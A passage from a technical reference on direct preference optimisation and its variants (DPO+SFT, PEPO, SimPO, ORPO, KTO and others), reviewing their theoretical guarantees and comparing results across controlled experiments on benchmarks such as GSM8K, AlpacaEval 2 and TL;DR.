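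Like χPO, DPO+SFT has a performance guarantee relative to any policy that the data cover well. Its shortfall in average reward compared with such a policy shrinks as 1/√N for N pairs, provided that β shrinks at the same rate. The pairs need not come from the reference policy, but they must cover the baseline, so the preferred responses are a natural choice of baseline.

The weak point is the first step, which assumes that the average of any two rewards in the class is also in the class. This is not generally true of neural networks with a fixed architecture. Huang and colleagues prove that DPO+SFT can fail without such a condition, and their four-response example shows why. The two candidate rewards are mirror images, so the supervised term has the same value for both. Their average would assign the two unseen responses no more reward than the safe one, but it is not in the class.

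Liu, Lu and colleagues tested the method on two 7-billion-parameter models with η = 0.005. The method kept the log-probabilities of preferred responses well above those under DPO. GPT-4 preferred its responses to DPO's 56% of the time for the Mistral model and 54% for the Gemma model, but with 150 prompts per comparison, neither result is clearly different from 50%. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 21.2% to 23.3% and from 15.4% to 15.5%, respectively. In the earlier Cal-DPO comparison, adding a supervised term lowered DPO's win rate on both TL;DR and HH.

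### A pessimistic ensemble

Some of the models that wrote UltraFeedback's responses are proprietary, so developers can't compute how probable the responses were under those models. Barla and colleagues designed pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation (PEPO) for this case. Instead of measuring uncertainty by distance from a known policy, it trains several policies and looks for disagreement:

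1. Split the preference pairs into L separate parts of equal size.
2. Train one policy on each part with the loss −log σ(margin + λ), where λ > 0 reduces the margin needed to fit a label.
3. For each response, take the lowest probability that any of the L policies gives it, after a correction that puts the policies on a common scale.
4. Rescale these lowest values so that they sum to one.

In the theory, λ depends on the number of labels. If a response has won 8 of 10 comparisons, λ is 0.69, and if it has won 80 of 100, λ is 0.10. The final policy is

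π_out(y|x) proportional to the minimum over k of π_k(y|x) exp(−ζ_k(x))

where ζ_k(x) is the average log-ratio log(π_k/π_ref) over responses to the same prompt in the other parts of the data.

Suppose two policies trained on B–C comparisons assign A, B and C probabilities of (0.18, 0.29, 0.53) and (0.90, 0.036, 0.064). They agree on the relative probabilities of B and C but not on A. Taking the minimum without the correction and rescaling gives (0.64, 0.13, 0.23), which still favours A. The correction makes the two policies' values for B and C match, so the minimum uses the lower estimate for A and gives (0.18, 0.29, 0.53). The correction cannot be computed for a new prompt, which has no stored responses.

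There are too many possible responses to sum their minimum probabilities, so the exact version uses rejection sampling. It draws a response from one policy and accepts it with a probability equal to the minimum for that response divided by that policy's corrected value. The more the policies disagree, the more draws this takes.

PEPO's guarantee requires only single-policy coverage and no knowledge of the policy that produced the data. It also applies to the KL-penalised objective at any fixed β, so it is closer to a statement about estimating π* than the other two guarantees, which concern average reward. But it holds only for tabular policies, and the bound on the shortfall grows in proportion to the number of possible responses, which makes it useless for text. The theory also requires 19 policies for just one prompt and three responses at 95% confidence, whereas two or three policies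 worked best in the language-model experiments.

Those experiments used a faster approximation that combines the policies token by token and lacks the guarantee. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2 against the starting model, with each method at its best epoch:

| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO+SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

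With enough policies in the ensemble, PEPO's win rate levelled off during training instead of falling. Barla and colleagues attribute its lead over the other methods to the unknown source of the UltraFeedback responses, which breaks those methods' assumptions. A simulation with three responses supports part of this explanation. When the reference policy had produced the data, PEPO and χPO both beat DPO. When the data mostly contained the best response but the reference policy almost never gave it, χPO wrongly treated that response as poorly covered and rejected it, while PEPO found it.

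The language-model results do not show that pessimism caused the gain, since combining several models often helps by itself. In a related test, Barla and colleagues replaced the minimum with the policies' average probability minus a multiple of their standard deviation. In theory, the multiple should be √(L − 1) for L policies, or about 1.4 for three, but 0.1, which gives nearly an ordinary average, worked better.

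The ensemble needs little extra memory because the policies share one frozen model and differ only in small adapters. However, generation is slower than with DPO, and the result is a sampling procedure with no single set of weights, so developers cannot use it as the starting point for further training.

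## How the variants compare in controlled experiments

Most of the results so far come from papers that introduce a method and compare it with DPO. The methods can't be ranked by comparing scores across these papers, because DPO's own score varies too much between experiments. On AlpacaEval 2, for example, DPO scores 15.4% in the Gemma experiment on the supervised term and 53.2% in the experiment on updating the generating model. That difference is several times larger than the usual gap between DPO and an offline variant.

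### Why separate results do not line up

In *RainbowPO*, Zhao and colleagues point to differences in base models, preference data, experimental set-ups and evaluation metrics. Tuning also matters. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) found in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* that DPO did best on UltraFeedback with β between 0.003 and 0.01, far below the default of 0.1. Variants compared only with DPO at 0.1, such as rating DPO, may therefore owe part of their lead to a weak baseline.

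The judges' bias towards length also complicates comparisons, because DPO can teach a model to write responses longer than both the preferred and the rejected ones. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of 13-billion-parameter models in which win rates correlated at 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in a response. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists length and style among the shortcuts that models can exploit under both RLHF and DPO.

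AlpacaEval 2 therefore reports a length-controlled win rate as well as the raw one. It uses a regression to estimate how often the judge would prefer a model's responses if they were as long as the baseline's. The correction can change which of two methods ranks higher. In one experiment by Gorbatovski and colleagues, a loss called ORPO scored 24.1% and DPO 23.4% with length control, but ORPO scored 17.8% and DPO 20.0% without it. Both differences were within the margin of error.

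Developers can also correct for length in the loss by dividing each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response. Zhao and colleagues found that this made DPO's responses shorter at every β they tried. But even with unlimited labels, the solution is then generally not π*, because log(π/π_ref) is proportional to the response's length multiplied by the sum of its reward and a constant for the prompt.

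### SimPO, ORPO and KTO

Three more losses appear in most comparisons. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO), which Meng, Xia and Chen proposed in 2024, replaces the implicit reward with the average log-probability per token:

−log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ )

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response and γ is a margin that the developer chooses. SimPO has no reference policy, which saves memory but means that it does not estimate π*. If people like a 50-token response and a 100-token response equally, the ratio of their probabilities is the same under π* as under the reference policy. SimPO instead pushes their average log-probabilities per token towards equality, whatever the reference policy was.

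In the three-response example with β = 1, γ = 0 and one token per response, SimPO converges to (0.09, 0.24, 0.67), the optimal policy for a uniform reference, whereas π* is (0.18, 0.29, 0.53). A positive γ also exaggerates reward differences. At γ = 0.5, a true difference of 1 becomes 1.28. Zhao and colleagues found that adding γ to ordinary DPO steadily lowered its performance, and they argue that γ substitutes for the missing reference policy in SimPO.

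Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), from Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), combines supervised and preference training in one loss:

−log p_w − λ log σ( log(p_w/(1 − p_w)) − log(p_l/(1 − p_l)) )

where p_w and p_l are the probabilities of the two responses after length normalisation, π_θ(y|x)^(1/|y|). ORPO has no reference policy either, and its first term pulls the model towards imitating the preferred responses. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that ORPO worked much better after a separate round of supervised training and without the first term. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 14.8% to 24.1%. Two studies of "ORPO" may therefore be testing different procedures.

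Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), from Ethayarajh and colleagues (2024), needs only a label of "good" or "bad" for each response. On preference pairs, developers treat the preferred response as good and the rejected one as bad. The loss is

1 − σ(r̂_θ(x,y) − z) for a good response

1 − σ(z − r̂_θ(x,y)) for a bad response

where r̂_θ is DPO's implicit reward and z is β times the average KL divergence from the reference policy. KTO keeps the reference policy but still does not estimate π*. If a share q of a response's labels are good, and z is fixed, the average loss is q + (1 − 2q)σ(r̂_θ − z). Whenever q is above one half, this keeps falling as the implicit reward rises. KTO therefore pushes a response with 55% good labels in the same direction as one with 99%, and has no finite stopping point for either.

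Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) removes the reference policy from DPO and adds a supervised term. SimPO, ORPO and CPO can produce useful models, but their scores are not evidence of how well anyone can estimate π*.

### Twenty losses on school maths

The largest controlled comparison of losses is by Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*. It trains Qwen 2.5 Instruct models on preference pairs made from their own answers to the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, and tests them on the benchmark's 1,319 test problems. The data, optimiser and learning rate are the same for every loss, and each loss uses its published default settings. At 1.5 billion parameters, Li ran 20 losses with five random seeds each. The table gives the losses that this reference has discussed, along with AlphaPO, a variation on SimPO:

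| Loss | Accuracy | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPO-Positive | 53.6% | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.2% | 1.6 | +2.4 | 0.093 |
| CPO | 51.4% | 1.6 | +1.7 | 0.219 |
| Conservative DPO | 50.7% | 1.9 | +1.0 | 0.492 |
| KTO | 50.5% | 2.1 | +0.7 | 0.621 |
| Hinge | 49.9% | 2.4 | +0.1 | 0.945 |
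| DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 | – | – |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% | 5.1 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

The other nine losses scored between 45.8% and 52.6%. With 19 comparisons against DPO, some could look significant by chance, so Li applied a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/19 ≈ 0.0026. At that threshold, no loss beat DPO and only SimPO did significantly worse.

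This is weaker evidence of equality than it sounds. Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1 point. With standard deviations of about 2 points and the corrected threshold, the detectable difference is closer to 7 points. ORPO or DPO-Positive could therefore be a few points better than DPO on this task. Li also reports that 12 of the 20 losses ended training with exactly the same loss value on all five seeds, because the software ignored the seed when it shuffled the data. If those runs were identical, their accuracy should be too, but the reported accuracy varies between seeds for every loss.

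SimPO's poor result probably has a lot to do with its settings, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5. With these, the gradient weight is 0.62 when the two responses have the same average log-probability per token, and it falls only to 0.60 when the preferred response's average is higher by 1, which is a large gap. The updates therefore stay almost as strong on pairs the model already separates, much like the unlikelihood training that produced repetitive text in the original DPO experiments. In maths experiments with the same family of models, Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best SimPO results at β = 20. With that β and the γ of 16 they used for the 7-billion-parameter model, the same gap reduces the weight from 1.00 to 0.02.

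At 7 billion parameters, Li found a different order:

| Training | Strict matching | Flexible matching |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% |
| DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SFT | 76.4% | 80.3% |

SimPO leads DPO by 26 test problems under strict matching, which counts an answer only if it is in the expected format. Under flexible matching, which extracts a number from the response whatever its format, DPO leads SimPO by 4 points. Li acknowledges that formatting contributes to this reversal. The 7B experiments had at most two seeds per method, and the shuffling fault made the repeated runs identical, so they provide no estimate of the variation between runs.

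Formatting also explains the strange results at 3 billion parameters, where the untrained model scored 62.9% with flexible matching but 10.7% with strict matching. The methods hardly differed on tasks other than GSM8K. At 1.5 billion parameters, five of them scored within 0.54 points of each other on MATH, a harder set of problems, and six were within 0.47 points on average across three general benchmarks.

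The study covers one model family, one training task and synthetic pairs. Maths answers are right or wrong, so the study provides little evidence about how the losses handle disagreement between people. Fixed settings are realistic for developers who do not tune, but they cannot show the best performance each loss can achieve.

### Eight tuned losses

To address the tuning problem, Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight losses, trying at least six values of β and several learning rates for most of them. The experiments used about 651 GPU-days. Four of the losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) are pairwise, meaning they depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. The other four (Cal-DPO and the less common APO-Zero, NCA and ASFT) are pointwise, meaning they also push each score towards a level of its own.

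The choice of loss made little difference on TL;DR. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and GPT-4o as the judge, seven of the losses had win rates between 90.2% and 92.6%, with DPO at 91.2%. ASFT was slightly lower at 87.2%. The margin of error with 500 posts is about 2.5 points.

On UltraFeedback, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise loss on Arena-Hard and both AlpacaEval 2 measures, for both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. For Llama-3.1-8B, Arena-Hard win rates were 19.0% to 21.5% with the pairwise losses, 13.5% to 17.3% with the pointwise losses, and 2.6% for the SFT model. Eight losses can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways, so a random ranking would put the four pairwise losses on top with probability 1/70 ≈ 0.014. No pairwise loss was consistently best. ORPO did best overall on Llama-3.1-8B, while on Mistral-7B IPO had the highest length-controlled win rate and SimPO did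 best on Arena-Hard.

A third set of experiments used maths problems, where no judge is necessary. The models were Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the training data contained 52,864 preference pairs. The table gives average accuracy over six benchmarks:

| Training | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 22.2% | 24.0% |
| DPO | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| IPO | 30.0% | 32.3% |
| ORPO | 29.7% | 32.8% |
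| SimPO | 28.9% | 31.5% |
| Cal-DPO | 29.4% | 31.0% |
| ASFT | 29.0% | 30.8% |
| NCA | 28.6% | 30.8% |
| APO-Zero | 28.4% | 30.8% |

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste capacity on shifting all the scores for a prompt up or down together. This fits the theory of DPO, since a pointwise loss requires an assumed reward level, as in Cal-DPO, and moving the scores to that level doesn't improve the ranking of responses. The gap between pointwise and pairwise losses appeared mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty, which is consistent with the explanation but not precisely predicted by it.

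These experiments selected each β by performance, not by closeness to π*. For Llama-3.1-8B, DPO performed best with β = 0.003, at which the reference hardly constrains the target policy. In a plot of length-controlled win rate against KL divergence for this model, the pairwise losses reached higher win rates, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

### Other tests on HH, TL;DR and UltraFeedback

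Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, compared 18 methods in more than 3,500 training runs. They started from Gemma models with 2 billion parameters and gave every method the same tuning budget, with three values for each of three settings. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model then compared each method's best policy with the SFT model on 200 prompts:

| Method | TL;DR | HH |
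|---|---|---|
| DPO (online) | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| RSO | 61% | 66% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |
| SLiC | 48% | 52% |
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

DPO did well on both datasets, but this was an online version that collected new preferences during training, so its lead over the other preference losses may come from newer data. The loss may also differ from standard DPO, because the best run on TL;DR used β = 0, where the standard loss is constant and the model can't learn from it. Spangher and colleagues describe β as a weight on staying near the SFT model, which suggests a separate penalty.

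The judge was right only about 70% of the time. If its errors are random, true win rates of 60% and 80% would appear as 54% and 62%, and with 200 prompts each figure has a margin of error of about 7 points. The results are therefore precise enough to distinguish DPO from SLiC but not from RSO. Most methods also did best at the lowest learning rate tested, so even lower rates may work better.

In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO. When training started from an SFT model, KTO did best on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10, and on every other type of task except a broad knowledge test. On that test, MMLU, all four methods scored slightly below the SFT model's 60.9%. All four did best on MT-Bench when trained on only 1,000 to 10,000 of the roughly 63,000 pairs. This resembles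 the over-optimisation in the TL;DR experiments, where the best checkpoint often came early in training.

KTO's advantage was less clear when Saeidi and colleagues started from Mistral-7B-Instruct. In their table, IPO scored highest on MT-Bench at 7.60, followed by KTO and DPO at 7.51, the SFT baseline at 7.47 and CPO at 7.08, although they write that KTO was again best. On GSM8K, DPO fell to 33.6% from the baseline's 37.7%, while the other three stayed at about 38%. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, DPO was highest at 68.2%, compared with 67.0% for both KTO and IPO. The study did not repeat runs with different seeds, so differences of a point or less mean little.

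### Where the studies disagree

The next table shows how far each method was above or below DPO, in percentage points:

| Experiment | Measure | IPO | KTO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, 1.5B | GSM8K | +2.6 | +0.7 | −11.5 | +4.1 |
| Li, 7B | GSM8K | −2.5 | −3.6 | +2.0 | – |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, 7B | GSM8K | −0.6 | – | −4.0 | +0.1 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, 14B | GSM8K | −0.8 | – | −1.5 | −0.4 |
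| Gorbatovski and colleagues, 3B | TL;DR win rate | +0.2 | – | +0.4 | −1.0 |
| Spangher and colleagues, 2B | TL;DR win rate | 0 | −12 | – | – |
| Spangher and colleagues, 2B | HH win rate | −18 | −10 | – | – |
| Saeidi and colleagues, 7B Instruct | GSM8K | +4.5 | +4.7 | – | – |

Every variant is ahead of DPO in some rows and behind it in others. SimPO's results most likely vary because of its settings and the rule for matching answers. The tuned 7B result, 4 points behind DPO, is close to Li's 7B result under flexible matching. The two studies also differ in their starting models and training pairs, and Li trained only small adapters for the 7B model.

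The studies tested KTO for different purposes. Saeidi and colleagues trained on general conversations and then tested maths, so KTO's advantage there means it did less damage to an existing skill. Li trained on the maths problems themselves. KTO's deficit in the third study may be partly due to DPO's access to new pairs.

The results for IPO are harder to reconcile. When Zhao and colleagues tuned each loss separately, DPO did better than IPO on AlpacaEval 2, but IPO had the highest length-controlled win rate in the Mistral-7B experiment by Gorbatovski and colleagues. IPO's 18-point deficit on HH is the largest in the table and comes from the study with the least reliable judge. In the carefully tuned comparisons, IPO and DPO scored within about a point of each other on TL;DR and maths.

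### The loss compared with other choices

Li ranks design choices by their effect on GSM8K accuracy: about 50 points for model size, 10 for the type of training, 9 for online instead of offline training, and 1 for the loss. The first and last figures are misleading. The smallest and largest models already differed by 56 points before preference training, so it did not create that gap. In the 20-loss experiment, the losses that keep a reference policy ranged from 45.8% to 53.6%, a difference of almost 8 points, although some of that is noise.

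A fairer comparison looks at the effect of the loss and of another choice within the same experiment:

| Change | Experiment | Effect of the change | Difference between losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT to DPO | Maths, 7B (Gorbatovski and colleagues) | +8.0 | 1.8 across eight losses |
| 7B to 14B model, both with DPO | Maths (Gorbatovski and colleagues) | +2.6 | 1.8 to 2.0 across eight losses |
| Stored pairs to SFT-sampled pairs | HH, T5-large (Liu and colleagues) | +15.6 | 1.1 to 3.6 between logistic and hinge-norm |
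| Offline to online DPO | Math500, 8B (Lanchantin and colleagues) | +5.0 | 0.6 between online DPO and GRPO |

In all four rows, the other choice mattered more than the loss. The difference was largest for the source of the pairs, though the HH experiment changed the labels along with the responses. In the HH experiment, the plain hinge loss, which has no reference policy, scored 8 to 9 points below the logistic loss. So the loss can matter a good deal when changing it removes something important or when the settings are poor. Among well-tuned losses that keep DPO's basic form, the differences are mostly too small to detect in these studies.

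Li's 9-point figure for online training comes from comparing DPO with a version of GRPO, which scored 58.0% at 1.5 billion parameters. That comparison changes both the algorithm and the data, so the Math500 experiment, which kept the DPO loss fixed, is better evidence for the effect of new pairs. Online training also takes more compute. Li's GRPO runs took about 84 minutes on two GPUs, while DPO took 20 minutes on one.

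### DPO in published training recipes

Some published recipes, such as those for Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3, still included DPO in late 2025. Lambert's RLHF Book describes post-training as a combination of supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Preference fine-tuning, which includes DPO, mainly affects style and adds less to a model's capabilities. *Rufus-Air*, an open recipe from September 2026, uses online reinforcement learning instead of DPO for preference fine-tuning. It took only the prompts from HH, drew new responses from the current policy, and scored them with an open reward model and a penalty for excessive length. It used HH's stored responses and human labels only to analyse the dataset. These three examples cannot show how common either choice is.
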